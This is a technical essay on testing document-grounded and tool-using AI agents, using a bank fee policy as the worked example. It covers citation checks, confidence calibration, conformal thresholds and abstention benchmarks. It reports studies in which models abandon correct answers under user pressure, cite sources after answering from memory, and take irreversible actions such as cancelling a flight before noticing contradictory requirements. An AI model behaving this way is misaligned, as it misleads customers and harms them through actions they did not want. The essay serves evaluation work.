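An answer can mislead even when the source supports every sentence in it. Under Newcastle Permanent's newer terms, a customer who withdraws early must give 31 days' notice and accept an interest adjustment. An agent that mentions only the adjustment would score 100% for support, but a customer who needs the money within days would learn about the notice period too late.

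The supported share cannot detect this because it counts only what the agent wrote. The tester needs a list, drawn up beforehand, of what a good answer must contain:

completeness = essential facts stated / essential facts on the list

Croxford and colleagues found that medical evaluations often treat omission as a separate criterion, and count a fact as omitted if a medical professional would have included it. A bank could ask its branch staff to list the facts that an answer should include.

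The image-question test in the FACTS suite shows how much this check can add. For each question, people listed the essential facts and some less important ones. A response passes only if it covers enough of the essential facts and does not contradict either list, the image or common knowledge. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its responses but passed only 44.1%, so about one response in five contained no contradiction but left out too much. Cheng and colleagues set the coverage threshold at half the essential facts, which would be too low for a bank because an answer that gave the interest adjustment but omitted the notice period might pass.

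### Changing the document to expose memory

When a model's memory agrees with the document, checking a claim against the document does not show which of the two the answer came from. Jacovi and colleagues accept that models may have seen the FACTS documents in training. They reply that the requests are new, that all leading models train on web text, and that the test requires a model to follow the document even where it conflicts with the model's memory. This is a fair defence of the ranking, but it does not identify the source of any particular answer.

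A counterfactual document, such as the copy of the policy altered to give a $55 fee, does show this. FaithEval, which supplied the unanswerable questions for experiments described earlier, also has counterfactual documents for testing whether a model stays faithful to a text, even one in which, to quote its subtitle, "the moon is made of marshmallows". A bank should choose more plausible changes, because an agent that questions a $4,000 withdrawal fee may be behaving sensibly, whereas it has no reason to question a $55 one.

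The test should start with questions that the agent answers correctly from the real documents. The tester changes the fact in every copy the agent can reach, because a leftover original would create a conflict between documents. The score is

document-following rate = answers that give the altered fact / altered cases

Suppose the bank alters 50 facts. The agent gives the new version in 43 cases and the old version in five, and declines to answer in two. Its document-following rate is 86%, although the ordinary claim check had marked all 50 original answers as supported.

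The five old answers need investigating before anyone attributes them to the model's memory, since the agent may have found a copy of the document that the tester missed. The tester can help settle this by removing every version of the document and asking again. If the agent still quotes $40, the figure came from memory or a stored earlier answer. The model is unlikely to have memorized a fee that the bank set recently, but it is likely to answer from memory about common banking practice or consumer law, where the bank's own terms may differ from the usual ones.

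### Full support from a wrong document

An agent that passes all these tests can still give a false answer, because the document may be wrong or out of date. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, separates faithfulness from correctness for this reason. If the agent retrieves only the superseded policy and tells the May 2026 customer that withdrawal is free, a checker that uses the same passage will score the answer 100%, even though the customer will pay $40.

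FActScore counts a claim as accurate if the source supports it, which assumes that the source is trustworthy and its contents do not conflict. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to meeting this assumption. An index that holds two versions of a fee policy does not meet it, because the versions can contradict each other.

The bank can catch outdated sources by recording which version supported each claim and comparing that version's dates with those of the customer's deposit. This check will miss a misprinted fee in a current policy. To find that error, someone has to compare a sample of the agent's answers with the charges on customers' accounts. The same comparison would show that customers with 2024 deposits have been paying $15, and the bank could then add that fee to its approved sources.

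## Checking citations in agents that search for their own sources

A tester who gives an agent one policy document knows that the agent's claims should follow from that document. An agent that searches chooses its own sources, and may choose different pages each time a customer asks the same question. The tester then has to fetch the sources cited in each answer and record which pages the agent opened.

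Suppose the bank's agent can search both the bank's index and the public web. Its citations can go wrong in five ways.

| Fault | Bank case | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The agent cites a "Deposit Fees Guide", but the bank has no such guide | Look up the document |
| The source is not approved | It cites another bank's fee page | Compare it with the approved list |
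| The source is out of date | It cites the superseded policy for "early withdrawal is free" | Compare the version's dates with the deposit's |
| The source does not support the claim | It cites the current policy for a $15 fee | Read the cited passage |
| The agent attached the source afterwards | It answers "$40" from memory, then looks for a page that agrees | Alter the source and ask again |

If every document in the index has an identifier and a validity period, a simple program can check whether a cited document exists, is approved and is in date. Checking whether the document supports what the agent wrote requires the claim-by-claim procedure described earlier.

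### Citation precision and recall

Citation recall measures how many of an answer's claims have adequate citations. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, call it the standard measure of citation quality. Citation precision measures how many of the citations help support a claim.

citation recall = claims that their own citations fully support / claims that need a citation

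citation precision = citations that support their claim, alone or in combination / all citations

Suppose a customer with one deposit from May 2026 and another from June 2024 asks about both, and the agent makes four claims.

| Claim | Sources cited | Citations that support it | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current policy took effect on 1 March 2026 | Current policy | 1 of 1 | Yes |
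| Closing the May 2026 deposit early costs $40 | Current policy, approved fee schedule, savings-account page | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| The bank allows early withdrawal | None | None | No |
| Closing the June 2024 deposit early costs $15 | Current policy | 0 of 1 | No |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. If the agent drops the savings-account page and cites the policy for the third claim, recall rises to 75% and precision to 80%. The agent cannot fix the $15 claim by changing its citations, because no approved source contains that figure.

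Testers need both recall and precision because an agent can easily inflate either one. It can get high recall by citing the whole index after every sentence, or perfect precision by providing a citation only for its safest claim. Neither measure shows whether a source is approved or current, so the bank should give credit only to citations that have passed the checks on existence, approval and date.

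### Support and reliance

A citation can support a claim even if the model got the claim from somewhere else. A customer checking the $40 fee mainly needs the cited clause to state that fee. The bank also needs to know what the model relied on, because an agent that answers from memory may keep quoting $40 after the bank changes the fee.

A log of the agent's actions can only partly show whether its answer came from the cited page. If the agent never opened the page, it cannot have read it in full, but the search preview may have shown the fee. If it did open the page, it may still have answered from memory. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a log of actions is not enough and that research agents should link each key claim to specific evidence. Such links make it much quicker to check whether the evidence supports a claim, but an agent can add them after it has settled on an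 answer.

The altered policy with a $55 fee tests reliance more directly. Testers can't alter pages on the public web, so they would have to run the agent with a search tool that returns stored copies.

### Invented sources and unsupportive ones

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems from 2024 and 2025 cited. It counted an address as invented if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses met this definition. Some may have belonged to real pages that the archive missed.

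Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report, had the highest rate of invented web addresses. It cited 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's deep research agent cited 41 per question and invented 3.5%, or between one and two per report.

When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking addresses, the share of addresses that failed to load fell below 1% for each model. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged. A bank doesn't have to rely on the model to check citations, because the bank's own software can reject any citation to a document outside the approved list.

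Agents can cite real sources that don't support their claims far more often than they invent sources. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,863 citations from agents working on biomedical questions and found about 35 invented identifiers (0.7%). Of the 4,649 real citations it then checked, about 740 (15.9%) pointed to a paper that did not support the claim, roughly 20 times the number of invented ones. Checking only whether links work would miss nearly all of these errors.

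Citation checkers sometimes flag genuine references as invented. An early version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were invented. Most of these were errors in how the checker extracted and classified references. A second audit, based on the reference lists in the source files of 50 surveys, put the rate at about 0.14%. At that rate, a checker that wrongly flags 1% of genuine references raises about seven false alarms for every invented one.

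### Where research agents lose the source

Many research agents divide the work between components. One searches and summarises pages, another writes notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compared sentences from each component with the material that component had received, which let them trace each error to the step that introduced it. They used four labels:

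- **Hallucination:** the material does not support the sentence.
- **Reliance on uncited input:** the sentence depends on a note that has no source.
- **Uncited output:** the notes had sources, but the sentence cites none.
- **Insufficient citations:** the sentence leaves out a source it needs.

They applied this to three leading open-source systems, with 20 research questions. Components that summarised one document at a time made errors in 1% to 15% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that summarised all the results of a search together made errors in 62% of its sampled sentences. About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator. Roughly 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes.

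Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information, and gave it excerpts from the original pages instead of the written notes. These changes raised citation recall by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7 points without lowering report quality. The error rates are approximate, because a language model did the grading and matched human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences.

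The bank can apply the same fix by passing the policy's exact clause to the step that writes the answer, so that no earlier step can drop the opening date.

### Whether search reduces errors

*HalluHard* (2026) tests models with and without web search on 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Each conversation has two follow-up questions, and the model must cite sources for its factual claims. For every field except coding, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions and sampled up to five claims per reply. A grader with web search looked up the cited sources, read full texts and PDFs where it could, and checked whether the sources supported the claims. In coding, a whole reply failed if it contained an invented installation step, import or function call.

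The table gives the percentage of claims, or of coding replies, that failed.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

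Search clearly helped both models overall. With search, GPT-5.2's error rate in law and Opus 4.5's in coding rose, but only by two or three points, which could be chance. Both models are now several releases old, so the pattern of errors is more useful than the exact rates.

On research questions, search eliminated most invented references. The share of claims with a failed reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Subtracting these figures from the totals in the table gives a rough share of claims that cited a real source which did not support them. With search, that share fell from about 45% to 23% for Opus 4.5 but barely changed for GPT-5.2, from about 47% to 46%.

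*HalluHard* offers a plausible explanation. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. GPT-5.2 cited more papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages. A bank whose policies are PDFs should check that its agent can open them. Otherwise, the agent may cite a policy after seeing only its title and a preview.

In the fields that required citations, errors also became more common as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later. The researchers think models build on their own earlier mistakes because they see the whole conversation each time they reply.

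### Correcting an error already in the conversation

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested four openly available models. They asked each model hard questions without giving it any documents and kept its wrong answers. They asked the same questions again with one of those wrong answers already in the conversation, presented either as the model's earlier reply or as the user's belief.

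The researchers also ran two of the models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, as search agents over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, changing one stage of the search at a time.

| Stage | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Return 20 results per search instead of five | The agents found 8.6 percentage points more of the documents with the answer, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance |
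| Delivery | Put a page with the answer first in the results | The agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs |
| Delivery | Give the agent the decisive passage instead of a neutral one | Accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron |
| Completion | Count the runs that ended without an answer despite the decisive passage | Nemotron searched until it reached its limit and returned nothing in 19 of 51 runs |

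The delivery and completion tests used only 25 or 26 questions per model, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The tests still show why a bank should log each stage. If the agent finds the current policy but doesn't open it, a better search ranking may not help. The bank should also record runs that end without any answer separately from abstentions, where the agent judges the evidence insufficient and tells the customer so.

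In a larger experiment, Pagadala and colleagues gave the models the passages directly instead of search tools. When the passages contained the answer, a confident earlier reply ("The answer is...") lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 points but changed the other models' accuracy by at most two points. A user who insisted on the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 32.9 points and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss by 12.6 points. When this pressure caused gpt-oss to lose a correct answer, it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

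Other passages were on the right topic but did not contain the answer, so the model should usually have declined to answer. With these passages, a confident earlier reply cut abstention by 31.9 points for Google's Gemma. Gemma declined 383 of these questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer, but with its wrong answer restored, it repeated that answer on 160 of them. An insistent user raised abstention by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5. Nemotron almost never declined under any wording.

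Pagadala and colleagues caution that the increases in abstention may not show resistance to pressure. The insistent user asked for confirmation, and their scoring rule could count a refusal to confirm as abstention. The speaker and the wording also changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The rule relied on recognisable phrases, and the researchers added this analysis after seeing the main results.

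The bank can run a similar test on the 2024 deposit by asking about the fee in a new conversation, after a scripted agent reply that withdrawal is free, and with the customer insisting that it is free. In each case the agent should explain that the policy does not cover the deposit. After the scripted reply, it should also withdraw the earlier claim. The answer "I can't confirm that" needs a separate label, because the agent hasn't told the customer what is missing.

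Citations can also cause a scoring program to mark correct answers wrong. Pagadala and colleagues ran a side test on one small model, in which the program marked 154 of 400 answers correct when the model got no wrong hint and none of 400 when it got one. In every answer marked wrong, the model had added a source marker as instructed, and the program had treated the marker as part of the answer. After the researchers removed the markers, all 800 answers were correct.

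## Estimating confidence and choosing when to decline

Claims and citations are usually checked after the customer has read the answer. To decline in time, the agent or the software around it must estimate how likely the answer is to be correct before sending it. It can then compare that estimate with a threshold, such as the 90% derived earlier from the bank's nine-point error penalty.

### Confidence in what

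For an agent restricted to approved sources, a confidence figure could mean the probability that the answer is true or the probability that the documents support it. These can differ widely, and for the unsupported $15 fee discussed earlier they were 95% and zero respectively. Averaging them gives 48%, which is not a useful estimate of either probability.

Wen and colleagues keep the two apart for a similar reason. Many systems abstain when the model has low confidence in its response, but that confidence is a poor guide to whether the question is answerable. The bank can label a set of test answers twice, once for truth and once for support from the current documents, and check a separate confidence score against each set of labels. Because the bank counts unsupported answers as errors, it should require an answer to pass a threshold on each score. Researchers developed most of the methods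 below to predict truth, often without documents, so good published results do not show that a method can detect missing support.

### Five ways to get a figure

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, compare methods by the access they need and what they cost to run. The main ones are:

| Method | Access | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's output probabilities | One run | Doubt about wording looks like doubt about facts |
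| Stated percentage | Text only | One more line of output | Often too high |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Text only | One run per answer | A repeated error looks certain |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, in its simpler form | About ten runs, plus comparisons of meaning | A repeated error looks certain |
| Classifier on internal activations | The model's internals and labelled examples | Little more than one run, after training | Weaker on unfamiliar questions |

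A model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and a program can multiply or average these into one figure. The figure applies to the exact wording, so an answer may score low only because there were many ways to phrase it. Raw probabilities can also be far too extreme. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, corrected GPT-4o's probabilities by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them. The best constant was 4.1, which in a two-way choice turns 98% into about 72%. In a variant called P(True), the program shows the model its own answer and reads the probability the model gives to the word "True".

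Asking for confidence as a percentage works with any model, but the replies can be coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. If a model only ever gives 95% or 100%, a threshold of 97% has the same effect as one of 96% or 99%.

The system can instead ask the same question several times, with some randomness, and count how many answers agree. Semantic entropy refines this by sorting the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, so "$40" and "The fee is $40" count as one. Then

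semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose that out of ten answers about the 2024 deposit, six give a fee of $40, three say withdrawal is free and one gives $15. The entropy is 0.90, on a scale from 0 when all ten agree to 2.30 when all ten differ. It also captures something that a vote count misses. If six answers agree and the other four agree on a rival, the entropy is 0.67, but if those four all differ, it is 1.23. The leading answer has 60% of the vote both times.

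*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten answers per question. Each method was scored by AUROC, the chance that it rates a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while entropy computed over exact wordings, P(True) and a classifier trained on the model's activations all scored about 0.69 or 0.70. The grouping of answers by meaning can go wrong, as when it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so treated the model as uncertain.

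A classifier trained on a model's activations learns from labelled answers which internal patterns precede an error. It takes little enough compute to run on every reply, but a company that buys access to a closed model cannot see the activations. Farquhar and colleagues found that their classifier got worse when it was tested on questions from a different set than its training questions. A bank would have to retrain it as customers' questions changed.

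### The error repeated every time

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. They say it does not suit errors a model makes consistently, such as a misconception learned in training. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this limitation matters. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 random samples had the same meaning as the model's wrong first answer. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered two sets of factual questions, and the table gives the range of AUROC scores across them.

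| Method | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Almost by definition, semantic entropy fails to detect errors that a model repeats in every sample, because the entropy is then about zero and a correct answer can't score meaningfully lower. Larger models made fewer errors that varied across samples but about as many repeated ones, so repeated errors made up a larger share of their total errors.

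A second model helped because it usually made different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. Models that search the same documents may be less independent. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models from six companies the same folder of finance documents and found that they tended to fail on the same questions, though the strength of this tendency depended on the scoring. If the bank's search returns only the superseded policy, a second model will probably also answer that withdrawal is free.

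### Calibration and ranking

A confidence figure can be good in two separate ways. It can match how often the answers are right, and it can be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Calibration error measures the match. The tester groups answers with similar confidence and computes

calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score needs no groups. It averages the squared gap between each figure and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

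Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower values are better for both measures. The Brier score also rewards a model for assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. On average, a model gets its best Brier score by reporting the true probability that its answer is correct.

The risk-coverage curve shows how well confidence scores rank answers. The tester sorts the answers from most to least confident and moves a cut-off down the list. At each cut-off, the tester plots the error rate among the answers above it (selective risk) against the share of questions they represent (coverage). If the ranking is useful, the error rate stays low until coverage gets high.

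Suppose two systems each answer ten customers and get seven right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 70% for every answer | 98% for the seven right answers, 92% for the three wrong ones |
| Calibration error | 0 | 29 points |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Selective risk at 70% coverage | 30% on average | 0% |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its figures are no help in choosing which answers to decline. System B is badly overconfident but ranks its answers perfectly. At the bank's 90% threshold, A declines everything and scores zero, while B answers everything and scores 7 − 3 × 9 = −20. If the bank raises the threshold to 95%, B gives only its seven right answers and scores 7.

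B is therefore the better system for the bank, although A has the lower calibration error and Brier score. The bank can correct B's confidence figures by replacing each one with the accuracy it observes at that level. This doesn't help A, because its figures don't distinguish one answer from another. Calibration error also depends on how the tester groups the figures. If every figure from 90% to 100% goes in one group, B's error drops from 29 points to 26 with no change in its answers.

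### Setting the threshold on held-out questions

Because stated confidence figures can be so far off, the bank should choose its threshold using labelled questions not used to build or tune the agent. Suppose it has 400 such questions, declining scores zero, and an error still loses nine points.

| Answer when stated confidence is at least | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
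| 99% | 40% | 2 of 160 | 1.3% | 140 |
| 95% | 65% | 8 of 260 | 3.1% | 180 |
| 90% | 80% | 17 of 320 | 5.3% | 150 |
| 0% (answer everything) | 100% | 45 of 400 | 11.3% | −50 |

The best confidence cut-off is 95%, although the penalty formula gives 90%. The formula assumes calibrated confidence, but the 60 answers with confidence between 90% and 94% were right only 85% of the time, so giving them lost 30 points.

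The bank should then measure the error rate on fresh questions, because the cut-off that scored best on one sample probably did so partly by chance. Even without that problem, eight errors in 260 answers are consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 6%. Showing that the rate is below 2% would take far more questions.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to give a formal guarantee for any model, however poor its confidence figures. Its basic form returns a set of answers instead of one. For each held-out question, the tester scores how badly the right answer fits the model's output. With 99 questions and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th score, counting from the best fit. For a new question, the system keeps every candidate answer that fits at least that well. The right answer's score on the new question is equally likely to take any of the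 100 ranks, so the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. An agent could answer if the set contains only "$40", and ask for the opening date if it also contains "free".

This guarantee applies to the average over all questions. If half of them produce a single-answer set, all the misses could fall in that half, and 20% of the answers customers see could be wrong.

A version for abstention limits wrong answers directly. The bank picks the lowest threshold at which

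(wrong answers given on held-out questions + 1) / (held-out questions + 1) ≤ limit

The extra 1 counts the next question as an error in advance. In the example, a threshold of 95% gives 9/401, or 2.2%, and a threshold of 90% gives 18/401, or 4.5%. With a limit of 3%, the bank would choose the 95% threshold. The chance that the next customer receives a wrong answer is then at most 3%, averaged over the held-out samples the bank might have drawn. Since the agent answers only about 65% of questions, the error rate among its answers could still be about 4.6%.

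Both guarantees assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the new question could swap places with any held-out one without changing the probabilities. Suppose the bank collected its 400 questions in February 2026, when early withdrawal was free, and introduced a fee for new deposits in March. An agent that still finds the old policy will answer "free" with the same confidence as before and be wrong about every new deposit. The method does not detect the change, so the threshold stays the same. A change in who is asking, or a new model, prompt or search tool, also breaks the assumption.

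According to Lin and colleagues, conformal methods have been extended to handle some kinds of distribution shift, but the standard methods do not cover agents whose later steps depend on their earlier ones. Whenever its policy changes, a bank should label new questions before relying on the guarantee again.

### Evidence that models act on their own confidence

The methods described so far apply a threshold from outside the model. In a study first posted in March 2026, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models already do something similar internally. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and recorded each model's confidence when it had to answer. They then added a fifth option, to abstain.

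GPT-4o answered 63.7% of questions correctly when it had to answer every one. It abstained on 56.6% when given the option, and its confidence from the earlier round predicted which ones. That confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or topic. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and the likelihood of abstaining changed gradually on either side of that point. The 77% figure is specific to one prompt, which included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and the phrase "better to be safe than sorry".

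The abstentions removed few errors, and accuracy among the answered questions rose only to 69.1%. GPT-4o's corrected token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90, so an external program that applied a threshold to them would probably have achieved higher accuracy at the same coverage.

To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, the researchers computed the average difference between Gemma 3 27B's internal activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model responded to 500 other questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. About 67% of the effect came from a shift of probability between answering and abstaining, and 26% from a change in how the model acted on a given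 level of confidence. However, the researchers defined high confidence by the gap between the best answer's probability and that of abstaining, so some of the effect may come from directly changing the probability of abstaining.

In the last phase, they told the models to abstain below a stated confidence, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, but GPT-4o did not apply it literally. When its measured confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time at an instructed threshold of about 46%, not 80%. By the same fitted rule, it would usually abstain even at full confidence if told to answer only above 90%. The newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested instead answered too often under heavy penalties, so a bank cannot assume that a model will abstain too much or too little.

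The wording of the instruction greatly affected how often models abstained. With the instruction that worked on GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases, 13 of which made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, where it should always have abstained. They used the best one. They also left out a Llama model that had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The study is good evidence that confidence drives abstention in models that abstain, but it does not show that a given instruction will make a given model abstain.

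### Stated confidence in recent models

Reasoning models seem to state their confidence more accurately than ordinary chat models. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, the correlation between stated confidence and the chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for the others. Stated confidence can correlate well with accuracy and still be consistently too high, and overconfidence was common on logic puzzles and on spotting hallucinations. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats overconfidence as a continuing problem in reasoning models. It found that models initially state confidence within a narrow range, which limits what later training can correct. Teaching them to use a wider range before that training improved both calibration and ranking across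 16 benchmarks.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and stating 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, slightly ahead of a human volunteer at 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than older Google models, so a newer model is not necessarily better calibrated.

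Sánchez's test is closer to the bank's situation, because the models had to search a folder of documents, most of them irrelevant. It has only 41 questions, each asked three times.

| Answers stated at 90% or more | Number | Average stated confidence | Right | Score at the bank's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% | −102 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% | −9 |

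Both models would have lost points on their most confident answers, and GPT-5.6-sol would have lost heavily. Some of that loss comes from the grader, which marked correct answers wrong if they used an unexpected format, such as a different way of writing a date. Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Sánchez puts that share at about 50% after provisional corrections to the grading. The models had no scored option to abstain, so the test does not show whether they would have declined if given one.

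### Confidence over many steps

An agent might search for a policy, open it, find the clause and apply it to the customer's dates. Suppose two of these steps each work 90% of the time. Both work 81% of the time if failures are independent, 90% if the same customers cause both failures, and 80% if failures never coincide. So even perfectly calibrated confidence estimates for each step don't determine how often the whole task succeeds.

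Lin and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, up to 50 steps to complete a chore in a simulated household. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no errors in those steps. The actual figure was 62%, because errors clustered in the same runs. Multiplying the model's stated confidences is riskier because it also compounds their bias. In chains of four separate questions, calibration errors of 16 to 20 points per answer grew to between 36 and 53 points for the whole chain.

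The researchers also asked agents at every step how likely their final answer was to be right. On 300 questions that required combining facts from several articles, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 71.7% right but was overconfident at every step, by about 25 points early on and 61 points later, though the later figure is based on only 13 observations. An older model, Qwen2.5-32B, got 65.7% right and had half the calibration error. But that average doesn't show that its confidence went from 17 points too low at the first step to 32 points too high at the sixth. Testers should report calibration by step, with the number of runs behind each figure.

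In the household task, the number of steps taken so far predicted success better than the agents' own forecasts did. For Llama 3.1 8B, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.29, which is worse than chance, while the step count scored 0.77. Correcting the forecasts against observed results reduced the calibration error to nearly zero, but only by giving almost every run the same low forecast, as System A does.

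Learning from complete runs may work better. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a simple model to predict whether a task succeeded, using signals from the whole run such as changes in confidence. This requires labelled runs from the bank's own agent, and the confidence estimate is complete only when the run ends. In the household task, the first wrong step came on average between a fifth and a third of the way through the run. The models were about 85% confident in that step, and at most 10% of the runs that contained an error succeeded.

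## Declining to act: agents that use tools

Suppose the bank lets its agent close deposits as well as answer questions about them. If the agent misstates a fee, the staff can correct it later, but if it closes the wrong deposit, the customer may permanently lose the agreed interest rate.

The reason to stop may also appear only after the agent has started. A customer might ask it to close a deposit and move the money to a savings account. Nothing in the request suggests a problem, but the account record shows that a court has frozen the money. An agent that reads the record before moving the money can still stop.

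*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a traveller asked to cancel a flight and rebook but gave contradictory requirements. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the traveller without a seat.

Tests of agents can reward guessing, as many question-answering tests do. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that the database tasks in AgentBench, a well-known benchmark, check only the final state of the database. An agent that guesses a record number correctly therefore scores as well as one that checked. They also cite a 2025 finding by Kapoor and colleagues that graders of web agents gave a score of zero both to an agent that abstained and to one that leaked a user's credit card details. They call the resulting incentive to carry on "compliance bias".

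### Paired tasks in AgentAbstain

AgentAbstain, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, such as a shop's order system, a flight booking service and a set of files. The tasks in each pair differ by a single controlled change to the request, the data or the tools, and the agent should perform one and decline the other.

In one pair, the agent has to find the boarding pass for booking STN-48291 and save it. The version it should decline omits the booking number, and the inbox contains several plausible boarding passes. In another pair, the agent has to copy a file into an archive folder, and the version it should decline adds an instruction to permanently delete everything in the parent folder. An agent counts as declining if it refuses, asks a question, or completes the safe steps while refusing the dangerous one. Stopping without an explanation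 does not count.

In 131 of the pairs, the user wants the agent to change something, for example by sending an email or making a payment. A program searches the tool log for actions that would carry out the request, and a language model, GPT-5.4, grades the agent's final message without seeing the log. To pass a task it should decline, the agent must take none of those actions and decline in its final message. In the other 132 pairs, the user asks for a report or a check, so the result depends only on GPT-5.4's grade of the message.

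The main score is

paired accuracy = pairs with both versions handled correctly / all pairs

If each pair contains one version of a task that the agent should perform and one that it should decline, and credit requires getting both right, an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. A plain average of the two halves would give either agent up to 50%. An agent that ignores the task and declines at random with probability q gets both versions right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

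### Results for 17 models

The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a paired accuracy of 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should perform, but only 59.1% of those they should decline. The table gives the average paired accuracy for each of the eight triggers and a bank equivalent of each.

| Trigger | When the agent can notice | Bank case | Paired accuracy |
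|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | Before acting | The agent must verify the customer's identity but has no tool for it | 67% |
| Failing tool | While working | The identity check returns an error every time | 56% |
| Risk found on the way | While working | The account record shows that a court has frozen the money | 55% |
| Missing detail | Before acting | "Pay it into my other account", with no account named | 51% |
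| Ambiguous action | Before acting | "Finalise my withdrawal form", which could mean save it or submit it | 39% |
| High stakes, no confirmation | Before acting | A request to close one deposit now covers the whole family's | 36% |
| Conflicting requirements | Before acting | "Close my deposit today, but keep it open until it matures" | 33% |
| Conflicting evidence | While working | Two bank records give different opening dates | 28% |

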